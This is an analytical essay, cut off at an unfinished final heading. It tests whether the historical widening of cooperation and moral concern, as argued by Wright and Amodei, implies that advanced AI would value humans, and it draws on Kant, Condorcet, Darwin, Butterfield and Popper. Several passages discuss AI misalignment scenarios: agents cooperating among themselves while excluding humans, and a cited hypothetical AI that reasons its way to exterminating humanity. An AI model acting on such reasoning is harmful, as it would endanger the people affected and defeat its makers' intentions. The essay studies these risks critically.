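# The historical expansion of cooperation and moral concern as an argument that advanced AI would share cooperative values

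## The argument and the terms it uses

Human beings once cooperated in small bands, and today they trade with strangers on every continent. Some writers hold that moral concern widened over the same period, and that wider cooperation caused it to. If they are right, and if the link between the two persists, then machines more capable than humans should also be cooperative and care what happens to the humans around them. This is a directional argument, meaning a claim that history tends towards wider cooperation and moral concern for a reason that will continue to operate. Versions of it appear in the work of the journalist Robert Wright and of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The economist Scott Sumner defends a related argument, that growing intelligence makes agents more ethical.

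Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. Larger networks of cooperation pay. Their members end up better off than they would in smaller ones.
2. Such networks have grown through history, from bands to villages to states to a world economy.
3. Moral concern grew along with them, so that people came to count the interests of more and more others.
4. The growth of cooperation caused the growth of concern.
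5. The same cause will still operate among agents more capable than humans.
6. So those agents will tend towards values that include humans.

Steps 1 to 3 describe the past, and people can check them against the records, though these are patchy. Step 4 is harder to check, because two things can rise together when a third causes both. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, raise the possibility that economic progress or better technology accounts for most of the widening of concern. If wealth itself caused the widening, trade mattered only as one way of getting rich. Step 5 is a forecast about agents unlike any in the historical record.

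The argument works only if all of its steps are true. Someone who is sure of steps 1 and 2, and who gives each of steps 3, 4 and 5 a 70% chance of being true if the earlier steps are, should put the chance of all three at about a third. That figure measures only the support this argument provides. The chance that advanced AI will care about humans could be higher, because its makers might manage to train it to, for instance.

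### Mutual gain

Step 1 rests on the idea of a non-zero-sum interaction, a term from game theory for one in which the parties' total gain depends on what they do, so that both can come out ahead. For example, if a farmer with spare wool trades with a farmer who has spare grain, each ends up with goods worth 3, for a total of 6. If they refuse to trade, each is left with goods worth 1, for a total of 2.

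When two heirs divide six gold coins, every extra coin for one is a coin lost to the other. Game theorists call this zero-sum. Most real dealings fall somewhere between this and complete harmony of interests. Wright (2001), in *The Storm Before the Calm*, illustrates complete harmony with the three Apollo 13 astronauts, who would either all get home or all die.

The farmers' trade creates a surplus of 4 over what they would have had apart, but the example doesn't determine how they divide it. If one farmer bargains hard and gets 4.5, the other is left with 1.5, which is still better than refusing. Mutual gain can therefore be very unequal, and dividing the surplus is itself a conflict over a fixed sum. The example also allows the farmers only two choices, to trade or to refuse. A farmer strong enough to take the other's grain has a third, and the outcome then depends on the trade-or-seize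 comparison, which sets the lasting gain from dealing with a partner against the net gain from taking what the partner has.

Steps 1 and 2 require only a tendency. In Wright's version, new technologies make richer forms of interaction possible, and people then build social structures that realize the potential gains. Wright grants that the strong have often exploited the weak and that some interactions leave everyone worse off. He holds, however, that mutual benefit has outweighed both over the long run.

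### Whose interests count

Step 3 is about the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts for their own sake. Anthis and Paez trace the modern image to the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who wrote in 1869 that benevolent feeling first takes in the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the image in 1981 and added that reasoning had extended altruism beyond the family, where it began.

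Anthis and Paez propose that a community's moral circle has expanded since some earlier date if and only if the community now gives more consideration to a number of beings that received less than full consideration at that date. The definition doesn't depend on whether the change was good, so two people can agree that a circle has grown even if one of them thinks the growth was a mistake.

The definition can also mislead because it counts gross expansion, which includes additions but ignores removals. Suppose a society stops caring about one group of 1,000 individuals and starts caring about two groups of 100 each. The circle now contains one more group but 800 fewer individuals, so whether it grew depends on which of the two a historian counts.

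What people profess can also differ from what they do. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which about 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. They also say that around 99% of American farmed animals live on factory farms. Whether chickens are inside the American moral circle therefore depends on whether one measures it by professed beliefs or by behavior. The same doubt applies to all of step 3, because the written record preserves what people professed much better than how they behaved.

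The phrase "for their own sake" separates intrinsic concern from instrumental concern. A mill owner who pays for a doctor because sick workers spin less cotton shows instrumental concern, which means treating others well because it is useful to do so. An owner who keeps paying after the workers are too old to spin shows intrinsic concern, which lasts after the usefulness ends. While the mill needs its workers, an outside observer could not tell the two owners apart.

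This matters for step 6 because humans might have little to offer an agent that can do everything better and with fewer resources. In a footnote to *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong says that an AI skilled at cooperation, but cooperating purely as a means, would stop once cooperation no longer served its purpose. If all the concern that history produced was instrumental, the argument supports only the conclusion that advanced AI would show concern for humans who are useful to it.

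Concern of the one kind can, however, turn into the other. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent will miss good deals if possible partners cannot trust it. It may then have reason to change itself so that it keeps its promises as an end in itself, and to let others verify the change. Such an agent would keep its word even to a partner who had since become useless. This mechanism is promising for anyone who wants step 4 to hold among machines, because it does not rely on human feelings. But it protects only those to whom the agent has already promised something, and an agent has no commercial reason to promise anything to a being with nothing to offer.

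### What is possible and what is likely

The conclusion in step 6 is a form of convergence, the claim that sufficiently capable agents tend to arrive at similar, cooperative values. Some arguments for convergence don't rely on history, and Armstrong mentions two of them. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that any agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. Waser proposed that certain moralities are attractors, meaning that an AI would drift towards them from many starting points.

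Convergence in this sense is different from what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, which concerns means. Agents with all sorts of goals will want to survive and keep their goals intact, because both help with almost any goal. Armstrong includes the ability to cooperate among these means, specifically with other agents "of similar ability". So a writer can expect powerful agents to work together without expecting intelligence to make them moral. Armstrong's qualification leaves open how they would treat anyone much weaker.

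People usually object to convergence by citing the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. On this view, a superintelligent machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be unintelligent would probably not stay intelligent for long.

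The thesis does not refute step 6, because it concerns which minds are possible, while the directional argument concerns which are likely given the pressures that shape them. Armstrong says explicitly that the thesis is about possible states, and sets aside how an agent's goals might change over time. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack nearly always comes sorted by suit. Knowing that every order is possible doesn't help you predict the order of a particular pack unless you also know its history. Bostrom accepts this point and suggests several ways to predict what a superintelligence would want, including knowing who designed it and what they were trying to build.

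Both could be true, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson holds something close to this combination. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he concedes that a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips, but denies that this tells us much in practice, since among humans it usually takes some effort to separate great intelligence from decent goals. He calls this weaker view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". The evidence is all about humans, who share a great deal besides intelligence, an objection Aaronson anticipates.

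The thesis does rule out inferring that a machine must be good because it is very intelligent, so Armstrong concludes that we have to find out its goals directly. A directional argument based on trade and repeated dealings does not make that inference. Sumner's version, in which intelligence itself causes the improvement, comes closer to making it, but it too can be consistent with the thesis as a claim about what usually happens.

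### Two claims inside one conclusion

Step 6 combines two claims, one of which could be true without the other. The blogger Peter McCluskey separated them in a June 2025 reply to Sumner. The first is that entities who cooperate will dominate the world, partly because their ethics are at least as advanced as ours. The second is that humans will be among those they cooperate with.

A cartel shows how the cooperation claim can be true while the inclusion claim is false. Its members keep their agreements, share information and settle disputes peacefully, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

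McCluskey gives the cooperation claim a probability of over 90% but finds the trends behind the inclusion claim less reassuring, partly because they are harder to measure. Fairly objective figures such as income and life expectancy track economic cooperation, but people judge the growth of the moral circle by their current moral standards. A society that merely followed moral fashions would look back and see steady improvement, just as a society that was really improving would.

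McCluskey also doubts the argument because of how people treat animals. Most people know the objections to factory-farmed chicken, but they seem to decide what to do about it based on cost. As far as McCluskey can tell, growing human intelligence has not made people kinder to chickens or cats, while growing wealth has helped a little. If AI followed the same pattern, its treatment of humans would depend on factors that are hard to foresee, such as how many resources it needs to deal with us and whether it has any altruistic goals. Even if an AI did include humans in its moral concern, the result might be unpleasant for them. McCluskey notes that parents now restrict children's freedom to wander, much as a zoo keeps its animals safe but makes them less happy, and can imagine an AI treating humans the same way.

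In a follow-up, *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025), McCluskey says that uncertainty about where moral circles are heading is probably enough to bring a sensible person's probability of disaster below 90%, but that getting it to 50% or lower takes an analysis of the goals AIs are likely to be trained to follow, which the historical trend does not provide. Wright also does not think a good outcome is automatic. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*, that it depends on humanity coming together as a global community.

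The rival views can be sorted by the step they reject. The essayist Gwern rejects step 3, arguing in *The Narrowing Circle* that modern ethics excludes as many beings as it includes. Singer, Sumner and Aaronson reject step 4, since they credit the widening of moral concern to reasoning, knowledge or education rather than to cooperation. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give reason to doubt step 5. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, they call inclusive morality, which gives standing even to outsiders who can neither repay nor retaliate, a luxury good that erodes when people feel threatened. Those who stress the trade-or-seize comparison also reject step 5. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives the example of European settlers, for whom Native Americans' land could be worth more than their trade. McCluskey grants that cooperation is advantageous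 and has grown, but does not accept step 6, because the agents who come to dominate the world could cooperate well with one another and leave humans out.

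## Philosophies of history from Kant to the Whig historians

Since the eighteenth century, philosophers and historians have defended versions of the idea that history tends towards wider cooperation, but they have disagreed about the cause. Kant credited rivalry, Condorcet credited knowledge, and Lecky emphasized imagination. Darwin combined reason with natural selection, and also made a much darker forecast about which peoples would survive. The cause matters because there is little reason to expect a past trend to continue unless whatever produced it is still present.

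### Kant on rivalry and law

Immanuel Kant's essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) begins with marriage statistics. People marry for their own reasons, yet the annual national tables of marriages, births and deaths follow regular laws. Kant wonders whether history as a whole also follows a pattern that nobody planned, produced by people pursuing their own ends, often against one another. He calls this pattern Nature's plan, and he starts from the premise that every creature's natural capacities are destined to develop fully. A reader who rejects that premise can still follow most of the argument, because it relies on ordinary human motives.

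Kant thinks reason takes many generations to develop fully, so it can do so only in the species, not in any individual. He attributes this development to people's "unsocial sociability". They want company, but they also want everything to go their own way, so they expect resistance from others and try to get ahead of them. Vanity, greed and the wish to rule overcome their laziness. Without these vices, he thinks, people would live as contentedly as the sheep they herd and achieve little more than the sheep do.

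The same vices make it unbearable for people to live together for long without law, so they accept shared laws even though they would prefer to have no constraints at all. Under these laws, their rivalry becomes useful. Kant compares them to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because they compete for light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked. But whoever enforces the law is also human and will abuse the position unless someone else keeps watch. Kant thinks this problem has no complete solution.

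Kant then applies the argument to states, which relate to one another as individuals did before they had laws. Wars and the cost of preparing for them exhaust states until they form a league that protects even its smallest member, a step they could have reasoned their way to at the start. Within each state, a ruler who restricts citizens' freedom damages commerce and so loses power relative to rival states. Kant argues that rulers who understand their own interest therefore have a selfish reason to lift restrictions and allow religious freedom.

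Eleven years later, in the First Supplement to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant gave trade a larger role. He wrote that the "spirit of commerce" is incompatible with war and sooner or later takes hold in every state. Because governments depend on money, he argued, they will try to prevent wars even without a moral motive. Political scientists have since tested this claim against the record of wars.

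The Supplement also contains Kant's boldest statement of the mechanism, that even a race of devils could organize a state if they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws for its own protection and secretly hopes to be exempt from them. A good constitution sets these selfish wishes against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. The mechanism is useful to anyone extending the directional argument to agents unlike humans, since it doesn't require them to be kind.

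But Kant says the mechanism produces good citizens who need not be good people, so their concern for one another may be purely instrumental. In 1784 he had described his contemporaries as civilized, perhaps too much for their own good, but still far from moral. He expected morality to follow eventually, because states that stopped wasting their resources on expansion could educate their citizens, and because he thought a good constitution improves a people's morals rather than the other way round. He says much less about how people would become moral than about how they would become good citizens.

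Kant is best read as offering a hope that guides action, with a mechanism to show that the hope is realistic. Citing him as having proved that peace is coming overstates his claim. He does write that misery will force states into a league, and that his guiding idea could help people foretell political changes. Yet he also says that experience reveals "something, but very little" of the path, and compares the problem to plotting the sun's course among the stars from the few observations that astronomers then had. *Kant's Fourth Proposition* (2009), a chapter in a volume edited by Rorty and Schmidt, explains that "idea" is Kant's technical term for a concept that reason supplies to guide inquiry, so it is not a finding from the historical record. Kant is more explicit in *Perpetual Peace*, where he says that nature's guarantee is not certain enough to let anyone predict the future, but is good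 enough to make working for peace a duty.

### Knowledge and imagination

The marquis de Condorcet was more willing to make predictions. He was a French mathematician who supported the revolution of 1789 but came into conflict with its radical leaders, and he wrote his main work on progress while hiding from them. He died in 1794 after they caught him, and the book was published the following year.

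In *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, Condorcet asks why forecasting human affairs should be different in kind from forecasting nature. He argues that people who know the laws of a phenomenon can predict it almost with certainty, and that those who don't can still use past experience to predict it with good probability. A philosopher may therefore make conjectures about humanity's future, as long as he claims no more certainty for them than the number, consistency and precision of the observations allow. Condorcet hoped that inequality between nations would end, that equality within each nation would grow, and that human beings themselves would improve.

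Condorcet thought the growth of knowledge drove this progress. He argued that knowledge could keep growing even if people's mental capacity did not, because they learn to sum up many facts in a few general ones and to find simpler methods. An ordinary student could then learn what once took a genius to discover. He expected moral improvement to follow because he traced prejudice and oppression largely to ignorance. But after a long survey of recent advances, he admitted that slavery and barbarity still covered most of the world, and that a friend of humanity had to take comfort in the future.

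In the final part of the book, Condorcet also considers whether progress might stop because a healthier and more prosperous population would one day outgrow its food supply. He answers that the day is far off, and that by then people will have learned to limit their numbers because they will understand that they owe their descendants happiness, not mere existence. He takes the objection seriously, but his answer assumes that the progress in question will happen in time.

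W. E. H. Lecky's *History of European Morals* (1869) is the source of the sequence that Peter Singer later made famous, in which benevolence spreads outwards from the family until it reaches animals. Lecky introduced it in a dispute about moral psychology. He believed that people have an inborn sense of right and wrong. His opponents pointed out that some people had accepted infanticide, slavery and gladiatorial shows, which would be surprising if everyone had the same moral sense. Lecky answered that people in every age rank kindness above cruelty, but differ in how much kindness they expect and towards whom.

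Lecky gives imagination a prominent place among the causes of moral progress. He argues that people pity only the suffering they can picture, and that books and schooling let them picture the lives of strangers. He also lists growing ties between classes and nations, courts that take the place of private revenge, and peaceful occupations that replace warlike ones. He thinks that industry makes people truthful, because business depends on trust, but that this is probably the only way the growth of manufactures improves morals. His account therefore doesn't support the view that commerce makes people kind.

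Lecky thought the laws of moral progress had exceptions. He compared these laws to the laws of climate, which correctly predict that it gets colder away from the equator but can be wrong about a particular plateau. He also thought that every moral gain brings some loss, and that heroism and reverence decline as compassion grows.

### Darwin's two forecasts

Two years after Lecky, Darwin described a similar widening in *The descent of man* (1871). As small tribes unite into larger communities, he wrote, "the simplest reason" would tell each person to extend sympathy to everyone in the same nation, including people they have never met. After that, "only an artificial barrier" stops sympathy from reaching the people of all nations and races. But Darwin added that where people differ greatly in appearance or habits, experience shows that it takes a long time before we see them as fellow creatures.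 Sympathy for animals seemed to him one of the latest developments.

In a later chapter of the same book, Darwin makes a forecast that is hard to reconcile with this one. He attributes the lack of living species between humans and apes to extinction, and he expects the gap to widen. Within some centuries, he writes, the "civilised races" will almost certainly "exterminate, and replace, the savage races" throughout the world, and the apes most like humans will also disappear.

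The two passages do not contradict each other. In the first, Darwin says what people would conclude they ought to do if they reasoned about it, and in the second he predicts what will happen. He neither recommends nor condemns the extermination there, and immediately goes on to hope that future humans will be more civilized than the Europeans of his day. The two processes also differ in speed, since Darwin says sympathy is slow to extend across racial lines, while Europeans were already displacing other peoples when he wrote.

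In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin explains how a people can go extinct without anyone planning a massacre. He describes various checks that hold down the numbers of every people, so that even a slight new one makes a population shrink, and a conquering neighbor then often completes its extinction. Darwin reports that Maori in New Zealand compared their own prospects with those of the native rat, which the European rat had nearly wiped out.

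According to a commentary on The Victorian Web, Darwin believed that natural selection favors sympathy, because communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish best and raise the most offspring. If he was right, the kindness people show to their own side also helps that side displace others. Cooperation among powerful agents could therefore make them somewhat less likely to include weaker outsiders.

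If both of Darwin's forecasts had come true, sympathy would eventually have extended to all of humanity, but many peoples would have died out before then. A historian among the survivors could truthfully report that the moral circle had grown to include every people on Earth. Judging the process by that report would be survivorship bias, because it leaves out the peoples who did not survive.

### Butterfield's complaint about historians

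"Whig history" is history written as progress towards the writer's own values and institutions. It is named after the Whigs, an English political party whose admirers credited them, along with the Protestants before them, with the country's liberties. The historian Herbert Butterfield's *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931) made the term a standard criticism.

Butterfield thought the distortion began when historians had to shorten a long story. They kept whatever seemed important from the point of view of the present and left out the rest. It was then easy to divide people in the past into those who helped progress and those who hindered it, and all of history seemed to lead to the historian's own day. Historians mistook this pattern for a discovery, when it came from how they had selected the facts.

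Butterfield's main example is religious liberty. A Whig historian traces modern freedom of belief back to Martin Luther's defiance of the Pope. But Luther did not want such freedom, and Butterfield thinks he would have been horrified to learn that he had helped bring it about. Sixteenth-century Protestants and Catholics each held that theirs was the only true religion and that all of society should rest on it. Neither gave way, so Europe faced a problem no one had wanted, which was how to live with two religions in one society. Some of our religious liberty came out of the attempts to solve it. Butterfield says that asking how much of it we owe to Luther is like asking how much of the price of a suit should go to the inventor of the steam engine.

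Butterfield doubts that historians can trace a single feature of modern life back to a single cause four centuries earlier. If he is right, it would be hard to show that growing cooperation caused growing moral concern. But his doubt seems too strong, because historians can compare places where a supposed cause was present with places where it was absent, as Butterfield himself does. Where Calvinists held power unopposed, in Geneva and New England, the results were not especially liberal. In England the Puritans did help the cause of liberty, which Butterfield attributes to their having spent so long as a minority opposed to the government.

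The writer Paul Gottfried objects that Butterfield is somewhat Whiggish himself, because he treats constitutional government and religious liberty as an achievement to which Whigs and Tories both contributed without meaning to. Gottfried has a point, and Butterfield's account clearly resembles Kant's, in which quarrelsome people also produce a good result they didn't intend. But an account of how liberty arose can be correct even if its author is pleased with the outcome.

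Butterfield allowed historians to believe in progress, but he asked them to remember that they were assuming it and not to present it as something history had taught them. Kant does rather well by that standard, because he openly proposes to arrange history around the goal of world citizenship and says that this is no substitute for the work of ordinary historians. Condorcet does worse, because he takes the French and the Anglo-Americans as the most enlightened peoples and asks whether everyone else will catch up. Anyone who judges the past by present values in this way is almost certain to find some progress.

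### Popper on laws and trends

While Butterfield objected to how people describe the past, the philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), attacked the step from the past to the future. In Popper's sense, a law states that certain conditions produce a certain result everywhere and always. A trend is a fact about one particular stretch of history. Popper's example is population growth, which can go on for centuries and then stop within a decade because it depends on conditions that can change, such as how many children people have. Popper accused believers in historical destiny of mistaking trends for laws, usually because they could not imagine the conditions changing.

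Popper acknowledged that this does not refute every directional claim. Someone who can identify the conditions that produce a trend can state a legitimate law of the form "whenever conditions C hold, trend T will occur". To forecast T, they then need reasons to think that C produces T, and separate reasons to think that C will last. The length of the trend so far is weak evidence that C will last, particularly if something new is about to happen.

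Lecky only partly passes this test. He names several causes and admits exceptions, but none of the causes explains why benevolence should move through his particular stages, so his sequence only describes a trend. Darwin explains sympathy within a community by competition with other communities, and he gives a further reason for it to spread when communities merge. He offers little explanation for the last step, to all nations and races, beyond remarking that the remaining barrier is artificial, though artificial barriers can last a long time.

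Condorcet offers the growth of knowledge as a mechanism for progress and deals with at least one condition that could halt it. Popper separately argued that the growth of knowledge affects the course of history, and that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. Condorcet could answer that he was forecasting more knowledge without saying what it would contain. That answer works for the amount of knowledge but less well for morals, because whether a discovery helps or harms the weak depends on what the discovery is.

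Kant meets Popper's demand best. His mechanism is the damage that rivals do to one another, and his two essays imply three conditions for it to work. The rivals must live too close together to avoid each other, they must understand their own interests, and each must have something to fear from the rest. The last condition is the most fragile. Kant noticed that every ruler would like to secure peace by ruling the whole world, but he thought this would not last, because differences of language and religion keep peoples apart and laws lose their force as an empire grows. Both reasons are facts about human empires, and a ruler who spoke every language and could govern a continent as easily as a village would have much less reason to join Kant's league. Butterfield's history of toleration depends on the same condition, because Protestants and Catholics had to find a way of living together only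 where neither could get rid of the other.

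## The case that mutual gain widens moral concern

Kant explained how selfish rivals might come to live in peace, but he said little about how they would come to care about one another. Robert Wright tries to explain this by arguing that people tend to grant moral standing to those they can benefit from dealing with, and that technology keeps increasing the number of such people. Dario Amodei and the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas have since offered their own accounts. Amodei relies more on the appeal of certain values than on trade, and Agüera y Arcas relies on the way living things merge into larger ones.

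### From new technology to new sympathies

In a review of Wright's latest book, Scialabba (2026) summarizes the earlier *Nonzero* (1999) as the claim that evolution makes organisms and societies more complex, and that complexity favors cooperation. Applied to human history, the argument has three stages.

New technology creates chances for mutual gain. Suppose a canal could water the fields of three villages, but no village can dig it alone. Before anyone knew how to dig canals, the villages may have had little to do with one another except fight over pasture. Now each village loses by refusing to cooperate. They still have to trust one another enough to start digging, and they have to stop people from taking water without doing their share of the work, so they need rules and probably an official to enforce them.

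Some groups of villages will manage this, and they will have more food and more children than those that don't. Their neighbors will either copy them or lose ground. This spread of successful societies gives history a direction, even if most societies aren't wise. But a society can also use its food to support an army and spread by conquest. Like the sympathetic communities Darwin described, societies gain a competitive advantage from cooperating internally, however they treat everyone else.

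In the final stage, people come to grant moral standing to those they depend on. This needs explaining, since the villagers could regard one another as merely useful. Wright gave a psychological explanation in a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *The Evolution of God* (2010). He thinks the human mind evolved by natural selection to sort other people into potential partners and rivals, often unconsciously, and that this sorting shapes our opinions of them. If you are competing with someone for a job, you start to find reasons to dislike them.

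Concern of this sort is hard to classify as instrumental or intrinsic, because it is real but depends on the other person's usefulness. A mill owner with the psychology Wright describes might sincerely care about the workers while the mill needs them, and would be offended to be told that this concern was calculated. Once the mill no longer needed them, the same owner might gradually come to believe that they had always been lazy.

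Wright also thinks large societies need moral rules more than small ones do. He says the religions of hunter-gatherers seem to have had little to do with ethics, because people in a small band know each other and can keep each other honest. Religions started to discourage lying and cheating when farming brought larger and more complex societies. This supports a link between cooperation and morality, although a rule against cheating fellow citizens does little to protect foreigners.

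### Tolerance that rises and falls

In *The Evolution of God* (2009), Wright applies the same idea to the scriptures of Judaism, Christianity and Islam to explain why God is tolerant in some passages and murderous in others. In Deuteronomy, God tells the Israelites to kill everyone in certain neighboring cities, along with the livestock. Elsewhere in the Bible, the Israelites suggest to a neighboring people that each side keep the land its own god has given it. Wright argues that believers tend to be tolerant when they think they can gain from dealing with outsiders and don't feel threatened by them. When they think one side can win only if the other loses, they find reasons in their religion to fight.

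Wright told the Carnegie Council how this might explain several changes in ancient Israel. The Bible says that King Solomon had 700 wives and that the foreign ones led him to build altars to foreign gods. Wright suspects that Solomon saw his neighbors as potential allies, and that both the marriages and the altars were foreign policy. By the eighth century BCE, the prophet Hosea was demanding that Israel worship only its own god and complaining that foreigners were devouring the country's strength. Babylon later conquered the Israelites and carried off their elite. After the Persians defeated Babylon and let the exiles return, Israel was in the same empire as many of its old enemies. Wright dates two books to this period that are unusually generous to foreigners. The Book of Ruth gives King David an ancestor from Moab, whose people earlier texts treat as enemies. In the Book of Jonah, God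 wants mercy for Nineveh, the Assyrian capital, because its people are morally confused.

Wright finds the same pattern in Muhammad's career. While Muhammad hoped to bring Jews and Christians into a coalition, Muslims prayed towards Jerusalem and observed Yom Kippur. The harsh verses about both groups date from after that effort failed.

These cases fit the theory well, but Wright chose them, and he acknowledges that scholars disagree about when the biblical texts were written. The argument about Hosea may also be circular, since the evidence that Israelites saw foreigners as a threat comes partly from the prophet whose intolerance the threat is supposed to explain. Jonah is an awkward example because Nineveh had fallen in 612 BCE, more than seventy years before the exile ended, so the Assyrians were no longer a power that Israel could profit from befriending. The story may show only that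 people find it easier to forgive an enemy who can no longer hurt them. Wright's explanation allows for this, because it includes the absence of a threat as well as the prospect of gain, but either can occur without the other, so it matters which one leads to tolerance. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of dealing with strangers by running experiments on people with different amounts of exposure to markets.

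The theory predicts that moral concern will shrink as readily as it grows. If Steven Pinker's data on the decline of violence are right, Wright could say that opportunities for mutual gain have increased on balance, but he would have no reason to expect people to stay tolerant if those opportunities disappeared. Because the theory allows for both growth and shrinkage, it can account for Hosea as well as Ruth, which makes it more credible as history. But this also makes it less comforting as a forecast, since humans may have little to offer advanced AI.

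### Wright's test

Wright's *The God Test* appeared in June 2026. In an episode of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, Wright says the title refers to passages in the Bible where salvation is possible but people have to improve their behavior first (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). Humanity therefore has to earn the good outcome and may not get it. He considers it an open question whether people can build a superintelligence that treats them well and have a "win-win relationship" with it. He used to dismiss the idea that AI might take over the planet and now finds it hard to rule out completely, though he is surer of near-term disruption to jobs, personal relationships and security.

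He was already cautious in 2010, when he told the Carnegie Council that he was certainly not predicting that things would work out well. Scialabba describes the new book as neither alarmist nor boosterish.

Wright, who wrote *Nonzero*, doesn't trust the trend to continue, because in his theory people respond to the gains they perceive, which can be much smaller than the gains available. An engineered virus or a self-replicating hacking program would cross borders, so the United States and China both stand to gain from preventing one, but each may fail to see this if it regards the other mainly as a rival. Wright therefore ends the book with a plea for what he calls cognitive empathy, which means understanding how things look to the other side without necessarily agreeing or sharing its feelings. He hopes that the challenge will push countries together to some extent, but he doesn't rely on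 it.

The other reason is that competition between societies can't weed out bad rules once there is only one society. If the canal villages choose bad rules, people elsewhere can still choose better ones. Wright points out that if a world government turned totalitarian, it would have no rival, so he wants international governance to be as decentralized as possible. Although *Nonzero* describes competition as pushing history forward, *The God Test* treats it as one of the main dangers. Wright worries that competition between AI companies, and between states, could drive the technology out of control.

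Most of the cooperation that Wright calls for is between humans. Even if humans achieved it, they would still have to make an AI that valued them. His account of how neural networks learn suggests one way this could happen. Wright thinks training can rediscover mental functions that natural selection took millions of years to build, such as detecting edges in an image. If so, a network trained on human writing might also acquire our habit of sorting others into partners and rivals. This would help humans only while the AI classed them as partners, since the same habit leads people to think badly of anyone in their way.

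### Amodei on values that accumulate

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, October 2024) describes what the world could look like if everything went right with AI, and closes with a reason to think that history tends toward such a world. Amodei writes that basic intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are "cumulative" in a way that destructive impulses often aren't. Almost everyone agrees that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases. From there it is easy to argue that all children deserve the same protection, and then that people should work together to provide it. Similarly, people who agree on punishing unprovoked attacks can soon agree that the punishments should be consistent. Enough steps like these lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values. Amodei thinks humanity was already heading there "at least as a statistical tendency", and that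 AI could get us there faster.

The argument depends on what makes values cumulative, so that people who hold them can combine their efforts. Suppose ten clans each want to rule the other nine. They can't combine these ambitions, because one clan's success is a defeat for the rest. But if all ten want their children to survive measles, they can all succeed, and they have a reason to work together. Amodei says that the better values tend to put everyone on the same side, which gives those values an advantage even in a contest of strength.

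But six of the clans could also act as a cartel, robbing the other four and dividing the proceeds fairly among themselves. Amodei also passes quickly over the hardest step in his reasoning. People have presumably always wanted their own children to live, yet for most of history they did not conclude that every child had an equal claim to medicine. The step looks easy to readers who already accept its conclusion, which is close to Butterfield's complaint about Whig historians. Amodei does concede that his vision embodies political choices that not everyone will share, may not be realistic, and would take a huge struggle to achieve.

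Amodei illustrates the argument with Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a man from a tolerant, cooperative civilization visits a brutal empire and beats its emperor at the game that decides who rules there. The example makes the idea vivid but isn't evidence for it, because Banks decided who would win. Amodei also mentions a well-known post by the blogger Scott Alexander which, he says, argues that competition is self-defeating and tends to produce a compassionate society. Amodei doesn't give its title, but the description fits Alexander's *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015).

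Alexander's post is an allegory about two goddesses. The Goddess of Cancer creates life and orders it to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival, the Goddess of Everything Else, shows living things that they can follow this order better by cooperating. Single cells join into animals, which go on to outnumber the cells left in the swamp. Animals form packs and hives, and human tribes unite into civilizations because their chiefs grow richer that way. After each of these victories, the Goddess of Cancer tempts individuals to cheat their group, as tumor cells do in a body, and sets the new groups against one another. At the end, the people find that generations of cooperation have worn away their urge to conquer, and they are free to do everything else.

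As in Wright's theory, competition in the story produces cooperation because those who cooperate compete better, so it is not exactly self-defeating. Alexander is frank about the harm involved, and at one point the stronger tribes enslave the women and children of the weaker ones. The ending goes beyond Wright's theory because it requires creatures who learned to cooperate for advantage to stop wanting advantage altogether, and the goddess simply announces that this has happened. Elsewhere, Alexander has argued something close to the opposite, that competition will gradually destroy everything humans value unless some power over the whole system protects it.

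### What Amodei's second essay changes

Fifteen months later, Amodei published another long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings, but the warnings bear directly on the "statistical tendency". Amodei writes that it is "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough to handle the power AI will give them. He still thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

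The essay identifies some conditions the earlier optimism relied on. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel those people will be. Democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population. AI could remove both constraints, and Amodei doubts that comparative advantage would keep human labor valuable. Even a balance of power between several AI-armed states might leave each free to repress its own citizens.

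Amodei rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power, partly because models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. But he calls misalignment, meaning that an AI's goals or behavior depart from what its makers intended, a real risk. For example, an AI might take moral ideas to an extreme and decide that exterminating humanity is justified because humans eat animals. This 2026 example is in tension with his 2024 claim that simple moral intuitions, taken to their logical conclusion, lead to democracy and the rule of law. The AI in the example also starts from an intuition that many people share, but it concludes that extermination is justified.

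The two essays don't strictly contradict each other, because the first described only what might happen if everything went right. But together they present the tendency as much more conditional. Amodei's hope for AI systems rests mainly on how people train and govern them, and only a little on the direction of history.

Amodei and Wright also disagree about how far cooperation can reach in the meantime. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to stay ahead of China in AI. Wright told Lichtenberg that this is a "suicidal ideology". He told Rozenshtein he worries that if both countries believe superintelligence will bring total dominance, the one slightly behind will have a strong incentive to attack before the other builds it. Amodei's coalition would have the values that are supposed to win by bringing everyone onto the same side, but it would also give China, a nuclear power, a reason to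 feel cornered.

### AI as an evolutionary merger

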